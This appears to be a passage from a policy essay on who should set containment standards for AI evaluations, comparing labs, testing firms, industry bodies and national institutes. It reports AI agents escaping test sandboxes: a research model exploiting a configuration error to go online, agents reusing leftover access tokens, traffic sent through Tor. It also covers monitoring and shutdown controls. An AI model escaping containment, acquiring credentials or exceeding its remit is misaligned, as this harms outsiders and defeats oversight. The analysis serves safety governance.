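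Three months later, the company no longer relied on staff to make that decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without live internet access, and its systems automatically pause the work if a research model gets online. Staff can also halt a job by hand, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the same figure. If the control system becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models also stops.

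OpenAI doesn't claim that its sandboxes are unbreakable. It has teams of its own models attack them, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the findings. The new rules were tested in September, when containment failed again two months after the Hugging Face break-in. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI's own monitors caught it, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

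How much these rules cover depends on where OpenAI draws the line between research and internal use. Once a model has passed a safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. The rules for outside testers are less settled. Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents* reports that the company is revising the isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping conditions for high-risk outside tests.

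Outsiders can check very little of this without an invitation. In November OpenAI invited four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to assess its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. This is a serious form of access, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant it.

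Assessors would also benefit from a written argument to test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI describes that level of rigour as an aspiration for now.

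### What they know that others don't

The best argument for letting testing firms and labs write the rules is the detail in the rules they have written. An outside drafter would probably have thought to block the internet, but not to discourage the sentence "You do not have internet access". That advice came from people who had read the transcripts of the failed runs. Labs can also test a rule immediately by asking a new model to break the sandbox that the rule prescribes.

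A lab also has real authority over its testers because it can refuse to give them the model. Few others could do the job. Globes, citing CNBC, names METR, Apollo Research and Irregular among the few organisations able to run advanced cyber tests on AI models, and METR and Apollo Research are now assessors at OpenAI. A rule-maker that excluded everyone with ties to a lab would lose much of the available expertise.

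The claim that labs and testing firms see failures first is weaker. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's first search of its own records missed a case. The labs hold the records in which failures appear, but someone has to read those records to find the failures.

Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems did not prevent blind spots either. In the spring of 2026, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It later conceded that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Before the incidents, it had relied largely on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. Outside drafters who knew far less about Claude might still have asked who was checking the contractors.

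### Paid by the companies under test

The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* makes the basic objection that outside testers work under contract for the companies they assess, that those companies generally set the conditions, and that no independent regulator checks whether the environment is safe. Anthropic itself decided when its outside tests could resume. The article is wrong that Anthropic had not explained its new safeguards in detail, since its August post set them out at length, but its objection about who decides still stands.

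The worry about Irregular concerns its incentives, and experiments on auditor pay in other industries suggest that the worry is reasonable. None of these accounts accuses the firm of distorting a result to please a client. How much the incentives matter depends on which part of the rule Irregular would write. An open connection or a badly chosen name embarrasses the firm and its clients as well as harming strangers, so Irregular has strong reason to write good rules about both. Its interests diverge from the public's when a check would slow down a 48-hour job, when a client wants the realism of a live connection, or when publicity would hurt a client.

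The published rules are weakest on the last two of these. Anthropic leaves connected tests to case-by-case judgement. Irregular calls for clearer ways to share information between organisations, including a framework agreed in advance for sharing transcripts, but proposes no deadline for telling the public. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI employees can flag an incident for possible disclosure, and that disagreements go to the company's own Safety Advisory Group. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, but it could also have arisen because engineers fixed the urgent technical faults first.

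Irregular's silence about its other clients is the clearest example. When Martin asked in August whether more of them were affected, a spokesperson said there were "no current open issues" but would not say whether "issues" included undisclosed incidents. Irregular later said it had waited for its customers to comment publicly before giving its own account, out of respect for their processes.

Irregular seems to have acted faster in private. It contacted OpenAI two days after Anthropic had alerted it, and Meta also learned of its own case from Irregular, according to Globes. So confidentiality did not stop Irregular from warning at least some clients, which is to its credit.

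The public was served less well. Irregular said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment. Calcalist's report on Irregular's account names Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google's case came out in September, through the press. It is unclear whether Irregular considered Google's case part of the same issue. Either way, a firm that waits for each client to comment first lets its clients decide when the public finds out.

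Labs have trouble answering the same question about themselves. A follow-up letter from the office of US Rep. Casar listed several questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it could affirm that its first three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed in September that there had been others.

A white paper on best practice could also affect Irregular's legal position. Courts often consider an industry's usual practice when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, though they can also find that the whole industry was too lax. If other firms adopted Irregular's recommendations, Irregular would have helped define the duty of care for its own future tests. A lenient paper would make that duty easier to meet, while a strict one might look like an admission that Irregular's earlier tests fell short. Irregular took some of that risk when it wrote that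 better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind. A firm concerned only with liability would probably have left that out.

Labs, too, are tempted to keep their promises vague. In November, California sued OpenAI over its testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. These are allegations, but a lab's lawyers may well conclude that a precise rule is riskier to publish than a general one, because a breach is easier to prove.

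OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with Irregular, and have mainly responded to doubts about independence by inviting in outside reviewers. That helps, but Anthropic asks for more when it discusses slowing AI development. It wants any industry-wide agreement to do so to be "legible and verifiable", which it says requires coordination between government and industry. By that standard, Anthropic's own containment rules are legible, but outsiders cannot verify that testers follow them.

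Labs and testing firms are therefore good candidates to draft the technical parts of a standard, such as how to verify a sandbox or design a monitor, but not to decide alone when to allow a live connection, what they must disclose, or who inspects them.

A lab can also relax its own rule at any time, even if the rule is well drafted. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and a competitor that monitors less can spend that money on a better model. One lab's rule also can't bind another lab. If each client set its own conditions, Irregular would have to run similar tests under several sets of rules, often within three days, or apply the strictest set to all clients and hope the others agreed to pay for it.

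## Can the labs write the rules together?

If all the leading labs shared a containment rule, a testing firm would not have to meet different conditions for each client, and a careful lab would have less to fear from a careless rival. The labs already have a body for such joint work, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In 2026, models from four of these six companies reached outsiders during tests.

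### How the Forum works

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that collects best practices, supports research and helps its members share information. The Forum's *Our mission* says that member firms fund it through fees and that their representatives make up its operating board. In 2024 the Forum also promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field, but by September 2026 its description of its governance no longer mentioned one.

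The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the conditions for joining. A company has to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publicly acknowledge their risks, have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. A testing firm such as Irregular could not join. A model counts as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer several months behind the leaders could meet the capability requirement.

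The Frontier Model Forum agrees on texts informally. To produce *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, its staff interviewed safety experts at the member firms, held workshops with them and wrote down what the firms had in common, with input from outside researchers "where possible". Neither that brief nor the Forum's description of its governance mentions a vote, a period for public comment or a way to record dissent.

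This method tends to produce descriptions of what members already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from April 2025, describes three common ways to judge whether a model is dangerous. A lab can compare it with an older model already considered safe, test it for a skill that experts think stands between a novice and serious harm, or simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish. The report also recommends some separation between the staff who assess a model and those who develop it. But it adds that any other method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions "may be equally valid". That flexibility is reasonable for a young science, but in a containment rule it would let each lab decide for itself whether its sandbox was good enough. The report also describes the field as a whole rather than any one company's methods, so readers can't tell which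 members do what.

Secure testing gets little attention in these documents. The 2025 report does say that attack simulations should balance realistic conditions with "appropriate safety safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that by February 2026 every member had published a framework for managing severe risks. According to the Forum, these frameworks set capability thresholds at which a lab adds safeguards. They are mainly about what somebody could do with a finished model, and much less about what the model might do during testing.

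The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 23 issue briefs and technical reports as of 10 September 2026, and none has a title about containing an evaluation. The closest are a May brief on incident reporting and a June brief on security practices for AI agents, both published before the Hugging Face break-in. The only one published after the break-in, on 31 July, was about AI agents and biological tools. The Forum's best-known publication since then is about jailbreaks, so it seems to have issued nothing specific to containment since July.

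### A jailbreak scale in about four months

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it past its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary in severity, and until 2026 the industry had no common way to rate them. In November the Forum proposed a scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. The Forum's scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the gain applies and how easily the attacker can use it.

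The Forum probably built on an earlier draft. When Anthropic put its Claude Fable 5 model back on the market in the summer, it published an early draft of a similar scale. The draft runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK, and uses nearly the same measures, plus one for how easily someone could discover the jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Three of those four companies were founders of the Forum. The draft was public by 9 July, so if the Forum's scale grew out of it, that took about four months.

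Four months is fast for an agreement among competitors, but the subject was easy. One member brought a draft and had an established example to copy, and the scale only gives the members a shared vocabulary. No lab has to slow down a test or admit a fault because a jailbreak scores 3 instead of 2. A containment rule would require the labs that wrote it to spend money and time, and the members seem to have produced no joint text on containment in the same four months, although most of them had just had an incident.

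A severity scale for containment failures might be a good place for the Forum to start. The scale could have separate grades for a model that loaded an outside web page, one that entered somebody's system, and one that changed data or deceived a person. Labs could then report incidents in comparable terms, and a later rule could set a deadline for each grade.

### What one lab cannot do alone

The most obvious gain from joint rules is shared data about failures. Anthropic's first review found only six bad runs. If six labs with similar records pooled them, they would have about 36 to learn from, and a fault in a shared contractor's environment would show up as a pattern. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, so they had a channel before the incidents. It is unclear whether anyone used it to warn other labs about Irregular's environment.

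A joint rule can also remove the financial penalty for being careful. Suppose, to use invented figures, that strict containment costs a lab $10 million a year and cuts its yearly chance of a serious incident by ten percentage points. An incident costs the lab responsible $60 million and costs each of its five rivals $20 million in lost customers and new regulation. A lab acting alone would spend $10 million to save an expected $6 million, so it has no financial reason to adopt strict containment. If all six labs adopt the rule, each saves an expected $6 million from having fewer incidents of its own and another $10 million from its rivals having fewer (5 × 10% × $20 million). After paying for containment, each lab is $6 million a year better off.

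But a lab that signs up and then secretly skips the work does better still, because it keeps the $10 million benefit of its rivals' care and pays nothing. Honesty is worthwhile only if the expected penalty for cheating exceeds $4 million. If checks catch only one cheat in four, the penalty itself has to exceed $16 million.

The same calculation leaves out losses to Hugging Face and everyone else outside the group. Labs that count only their own losses will tend to agree on a weaker rule than their potential victims would choose, even if nobody cheats.

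### Weak texts, shut doors and competition law

If every member must agree to a text, it can be only as strong as the least willing member will accept. The Forum's members want different things. Anthropic and OpenAI have cut back their models' internet access. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed a new AI oversight body that the White House was considering, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. A text acceptable to all of them might ask labs to isolate tests "where appropriate", which would have changed little in 2026.

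The opposite worry is that the leading labs will write a strict rule that only they can afford to follow. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics suspect the two companies' calls for standards are partly meant to entrench them against smaller rivals. For containment, budgets matter less than who must comply. A rule could apply only to tests of dangerous skills in highly capable models, which would exempt most small developers. Open-weight models are harder to cover because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run and test the models without asking. A rule for the developer's own tests would still be worth having, but it would not reach the thousands of people who might test the model afterwards.

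Competitors can misuse a standard. In the 1980s, when a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic electrical conduit in its model code, American makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could face antitrust liability for this. A lab consortium would run a similar risk if its members wrote a containment rule around a product that one of them sold, or agreed to stop hiring a particular testing firm.

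People disagree about how much competition law hinders safety cooperation. Senators have proposed a narrow exemption for labs that share threat information, and tried to attach an exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion when labs agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Such agreements are much closer to the conduct antitrust law exists to stop than an agreement to block outgoing connections during tests, which doesn't fix prices or divide customers and probably needs no exemption. Lawyers' caution may still slow the drafting.

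### Hassabis's proposal, and what FINRA has that it lacks

On 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face announced its break-in, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a more powerful joint body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to establish a standards body with federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks it updates regularly, and would develop the tests for them. At first, labs would voluntarily share a model with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

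Hassabis wanted the body running within months and told Axios that other lab leaders broadly agreed (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). But Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026).

The template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). How closely an AI version would resemble FINRA depends on who approves its rules, how it is funded and what sanctions it can impose.

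FINRA can't put most significant rules into effect by itself. It files a proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then normally has 45 days to approve or reject it, although extensions and formal proceedings can stretch this to 240 days. Some routine changes take effect on filing. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. For containment, SEC approval is the most valuable part of the FINRA model, because it lets somebody outside the industry veto lax rules. Approval need not be slow. If the SEC had published a proposed rule on the day of Hugging Face's announcement, the 45 days would have ended on 30 August, a day before Anthropic published its own conditions for testers. The full 240 days would have run until March 2027, and neither period includes the time needed to draft the rule.

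Hassabis asks for federal oversight but does not name an agency that would approve the rules. America has no AI regulator comparable to the SEC. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but has no comparable regulatory power over labs.

FINRA's funding model would suit a body of AI labs less well than it seems to. FINRA charges more than 3,000 brokerage firms based on their revenue, staff and trading, so no single firm can endanger its funding by leaving or threatening to leave. A body funded equally by six labs would lose a sixth of its income if one left. Hassabis is right that large-scale testing needs a lot of money and that industry has it. A compulsory levy would protect the body better than voluntary contributions. A board like FINRA's, where governors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside it, would also help.

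FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and it can bar individuals from the business. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm with immediate effect before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body would therefore need a law to give its sanctions force and a public agency to review the harshest ones. The later stage of Hassabis's plan, in which a model has to pass before deployment, would need both too.

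His plan is also poorly suited to containment because it checks models shortly before release, while the 2026 incidents happened during testing. Withholding permission to sell a model does not deter a lab that never meant to release it, as with OpenAI's research prototype. A containment rule has to apply from the first dangerous test, and the penalty has to take away something the lab wants at that point, such as permission to continue testing. The new body would also run dangerous tests itself, so it would need a containment rule for its own staff. AISI has a public mission too, and one of its tests still got out of its environment.

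### The version without a regulator

The proposal quickly gained support, Kahn (2026) reported a week later in *A FINRA for AI?*. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that within three days of the proposal's publication, the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan based on FINRA. According to 李, officials drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly objected, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

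OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch it without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the labs had first wanted federal oversight.

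李 lists three tasks for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA): supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and creating a system for accrediting independent auditors. These overlap with much of what a containment standard needs, though containment is not on the list. Membership is undecided, but the organisers expect to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical, remarking that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

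| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight, with no approving agency named | None |
| Funding | Fees from more than 3,000 firms | Mostly industry | No public details |
| Participation | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that serve the public | Voluntary, later a condition of US deployment | Undecided |
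| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the business | Exclusion from the US market, in the later stage | No public details |

Without a regulator, SAFA would be funded by industry, as FINRA is, but would lack most of what makes firms obey FINRA. Reputation might make up for some of that. Two older industries show how much a private body can achieve with and without stronger pressure behind it.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

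American chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association made members commit to codes on pollution, process safety and other matters. In its early years the programme required no outside audits, and the association did not expel firms that fell short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tracked roughly 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted the toxic emissions they reported to the government by how harmful each chemical was, then compared each facility with others of its size and industry. Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. The programme seems to have attracted firms that wanted its good name, and it had no way to make them earn it.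 *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a different method to account for firms choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants.

But Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds, according to *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, a paper by the same two economists, also from 2013. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and may kill its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Containment failures fall somewhere between accidents and emissions. A break-in that makes headlines hurts the lab, but the direct damage is to outsiders, and a minor intrusion may never be discovered. A joint rule without sanctions might therefore do fairly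 well at preventing highly visible failures, but badly at preventing less visible ones and getting labs to report them.

Self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry. In 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO reveals the grades at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so those with badly run plants hear about it in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

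The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant, backs up INPO's peer pressure. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better after that. INPO's president sent the utility's board a scathing letter about the company's management, and its leaders soon left.

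Joseph Rees named his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power everywhere. That belief gave each operator a reason to inspect the others properly. But the evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than King and Lenox's evidence against Responsible Care. Performance improved greatly in the following decades. However, every operator had joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time.

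The labs share only some of the consequences of one another's failures. The summer's incidents damaged trust in the whole industry, but California sued only OpenAI, and a customer who loses faith in one lab can switch to another. In 1979, most utilities had local monopolies and lost little by showing a rival's engineers around. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling in 2011, and noted that drilling companies guard their methods from competitors. AI labs guard theirs at least as closely. They could ask METR or another outside assessor to do the inspections and show the grades to all the members' chief executives, which would keep the peer pressure without opening a lab to its rivals. But the grades would be confidential, as INPO's plant reports are, so the people affected by a stray test would learn nothing from them.

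## Can national AI institutes write the rules?

A national AI institute answers to a government, and so at least indirectly to the people whose systems a stray test might reach, whereas a lab consortium answers to the companies that fund it. Britain set up AISI in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar bodies, often built with British help. Most of these institutes can't give AI developers orders, but AISI has shaped how others run their tests, mainly by giving away the software it uses for its own tests.

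### AISI's sandboxing toolkit

The AI Security Institute released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025 as an extension of Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Inspect runs outside the sandbox. When a model issues a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and returns the result, so evaluators can allow, refuse or record the model's actions in one place. This control is limited because one permitted command can start a program that does many other things.

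The toolkit gives evaluators several types of sandbox. The simplest uses containers, which are separate compartments on one machine that share the core of its operating system. Another tool manages many containers, starting and stopping them as a complicated test requires. For high-risk tests, the toolkit provides virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. A model that took over one of these operating systems would still be inside the virtual machine.

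An evaluator matches isolation to risk by considering the model's tools, the host machine and the network separately. A model that is being tested on correcting errors in a small program has to run code but doesn't need the internet, so a container may be enough. If the model has to attack an imitation company, virtual machines are better, because it will be practising the skills it would need to break out. The evaluator then has to decide which outside addresses, if any, the model may contact.

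A team could use the AI Security Institute's (AISI) toolkit carefully and still let its agents reach strangers over the internet. AISI built the toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran code securely but kept agents offline, and its main concern in 2025 was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. In AISI's July 2026 incident, virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of its systems. AISI reported that no agent tried to break out of them, but the agents didn't need to, because their internet connection was open. A standard based on the toolkit would need minimum requirements as well as categories, such as a rule that no model with its cyber safeguards off ever gets an unrestricted connection.

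The AI Security Institute (AISI) has helped its American counterpart, METR and Apollo Research to adopt the toolkit. In its Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, AISI also invites other organisations to copy its design as a way of "building their own AISI". Software that many evaluators share can change practice faster than a published rule, because everyone who installs it starts from the same default settings. A bad default would spread just as quickly, as the fault in Irregular's environment did.

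### What AISI changed before it resumed testing

On 4 August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) promised changes to internet access, monitoring and test design, and it had made them by 1 October. AISI calls this the first phase of the work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with it. AISI then resumed most of its evaluations.

The main change to internet access is that it is now off by default, and staff must justify a connection before they open one. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, where agents were best equipped to misuse a connection. It undertook to build such controls into the ranges too.

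AISI's old monitoring was general security software, which detected the incident only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent that had used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. The new monitoring tracks each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block out-of-scope actions. AISI also added checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved in the intended way.

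These changes depend on a clear definition of what is out of scope, and AISI's working definition needs tightening. OpenAI explains that AISI considered its model's actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range, and because the task did not require them. The first condition is easy to check, but the second is dangerous in a rule because a badly written task may have no solution inside the range, and going outside could then count as necessary. A standard would be safer if it treated any unapproved contact with an outside system as a breach, whatever the task seemed to require.

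### The statement of 12 October

On 22 September, the British Prime Minister committed the country to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. The AI Security Institute described its role in this work on 12 October. The Institute believes that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. Hassabis's checks before release would come too late for these earlier risks.

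AISI wants to advise developers, not bind them. It is part of a government department, so Parliament would have to pass a law before AISI could issue binding rules.

The modest aim has advantages. Labs may speak more openly to a body that can't punish them, and AISI can revise its advice without going through Parliament. But the statement doesn't address the hardest case, a lab that reads the advice and decides that following it costs too much.

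### Australia's guidance

The government guidance that deals most directly with test containment came from an intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is responsible for both electronic spying and cyber security. ASD published it on 12 November 2026. Australia also has an AI Safety Institute, which had agreed in May to work with AISI on best practice in evaluation.

*Securing AI testing environments* covers organisations that test AI models for their cyber capabilities, or that test them before using them to defend their own networks. It focuses on higher-risk tests, where a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced its safeguards. It does not cover AI agents in everyday use, which ASD deals with in a companion publication.

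ASD wrote the guidance mainly for the senior people who authorise such tests, such as chief information security officers. This is sensible, because several of the failures in 2026 came from decisions about acceptable risk. The guidance is meant as much for a bank that wants to know whether an AI agent could defend its network as for a lab, so it is broader than Anthropic's conditions, which apply only to organisations that test Anthropic's models. But no leading frontier lab is Australian, so the companies whose tests caused the failures are mostly outside ASD's ordinary reach.

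The guidance has no legal force of its own. Even ASD's main security manual, which Australian government bodies use widely, does not bind an organisation unless a law or an official direction requires compliance. A customer could still write the new guidance into a contract, and a court might consider it when deciding whether a tester had taken reasonable care.

ASD's advice and AISI's changes have the same purpose but put the weight in different places.

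| Control | ASD's guidance | AISI's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Work out in advance how an agent could misuse it | Justify each connection and limit it with fine-grained controls |
| Credentials | Limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly | Not one of the promised changes |
| Monitoring | Monitoring and human oversight during tests | Monitoring built for evaluations, able to block actions as they happen |
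| Emergency stop | Test the shutdown procedure and make sure operators can isolate systems | Not one of the promised changes, though staff stopped the July runs within an hour |
| Trust in the model | Do not rely on prompts or built-in safeguards alone | Assume that a capable model may exceed its remit |
| Task design | Not one of the key actions | Check that each task is correct and solvable |
| Learning from incidents | Plan the response and use the lessons in later tests | Audit past evaluations and bring in METR for an outside review |

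ASD's list emphasizes credentials, permissions and rehearsed shutdowns, and looks like the work of people who protect networks for a living. AISI pays attention to whether tasks are solvable because it has watched agents fail at impossible ones. Neither list is enough alone. ASD's advice on credentials, for instance, would have helped only partly in July. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused GitHub access tokens that another agent had left behind. AISI had not issued those tokens, so it could not have set them to expire. A standard would have to limit the credentials that testers hand out and prevent agents from acquiring new ones.

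The table also shows that the two governments would have to give up little to agree on a common text. A tester could satisfy both at once on internet access, monitoring and trust in the model. But neither sets a measurable requirement, such as how quickly a shutdown has to work or how many minutes a credential may last. OpenAI's promise to stop a model's output within 35 seconds is more precise than anything in the table.

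### The international network

AISI and its counterparts abroad belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most send bodies that can only advise, but the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over the developers of general-purpose models.

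The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best practice document, in which members agreed on guidance for evaluating AI. The AI Security Institute presents the document as part of the science of evaluation, which aims to build a shared understanding of why AI systems behave as they do. Common methods let Singapore's government use a result from London without repeating the test. But a method can produce an accurate score and still put outsiders at risk, as OpenAI's playbook for testers had shown in May.

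AISI announced the network's document on 23 July, two days after OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in and two days before AISI's own agents began to misbehave. The first edition therefore could not have drawn on most of the year's incidents. A second edition that did would be more useful to anyone writing a containment standard.

However, the network has been slow. It dates from 2024, so its first guidance took most of two years. Its joint tests may be a quicker way to agree on containment. In a 2025 exercise, members tested AI agents together. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyber security. If members had to run the next exercise under one set of containment rules, they would find out within weeks which rules were vague or unworkable.

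### The United States

The American member began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical guidance. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's statement of 12 October names the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner. This appears to be the same body under a third name.

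As CAISI, the centre was the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. It was meant to make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and help industry develop voluntary standards. That mandate would cover guidance on containing tests, so no new law would be needed. But the centre has concentrated on what models can do. When it took on a new round of voluntary evaluations in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what testing standards the centre would use.

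On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials a deadline for producing a framework to test the hacking ability of advanced American models. They met it about two months later. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes pre-release tests of a model's offensive capabilities. The government invites labs to take part but cannot require them to.

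The public parts of the order and the framework include no instructions for containing such a test. The standards behind the framework are classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so they may cover containment. There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret, since a published list of hacking tasks would help developers train models to pass and might help criminals. Those reasons apply much less to containment, because a rule that testers must block outgoing connections reveals nothing sensitive. A firm like Irregular also can't follow a rule that its engineers aren't cleared to read.

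Secrecy would also make such a rule hard to improve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Her argument covers more than containment. She thinks it is premature to talk of auditing companies' claims about whether powerful AI might escape human control, because researchers have no settled way to measure this. Containment is easier to audit, because an inspector can check whether a connection was closed. Her objection applies more strongly to the judgements a standard leaves open, such as whether a test justifies an internet connection. If officials make those judgements in secret, outsiders can't learn from the ones that turn out badly.

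### What the institutes know

Institutes have seen a wider range of models than any single lab. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists evaluations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, evaluations of Chinese models that anyone can download, and tests of the monitoring systems that several frontier companies use internally. A lab that has examined only its own monitoring system can't easily tell whether that system's weaknesses are unusual.

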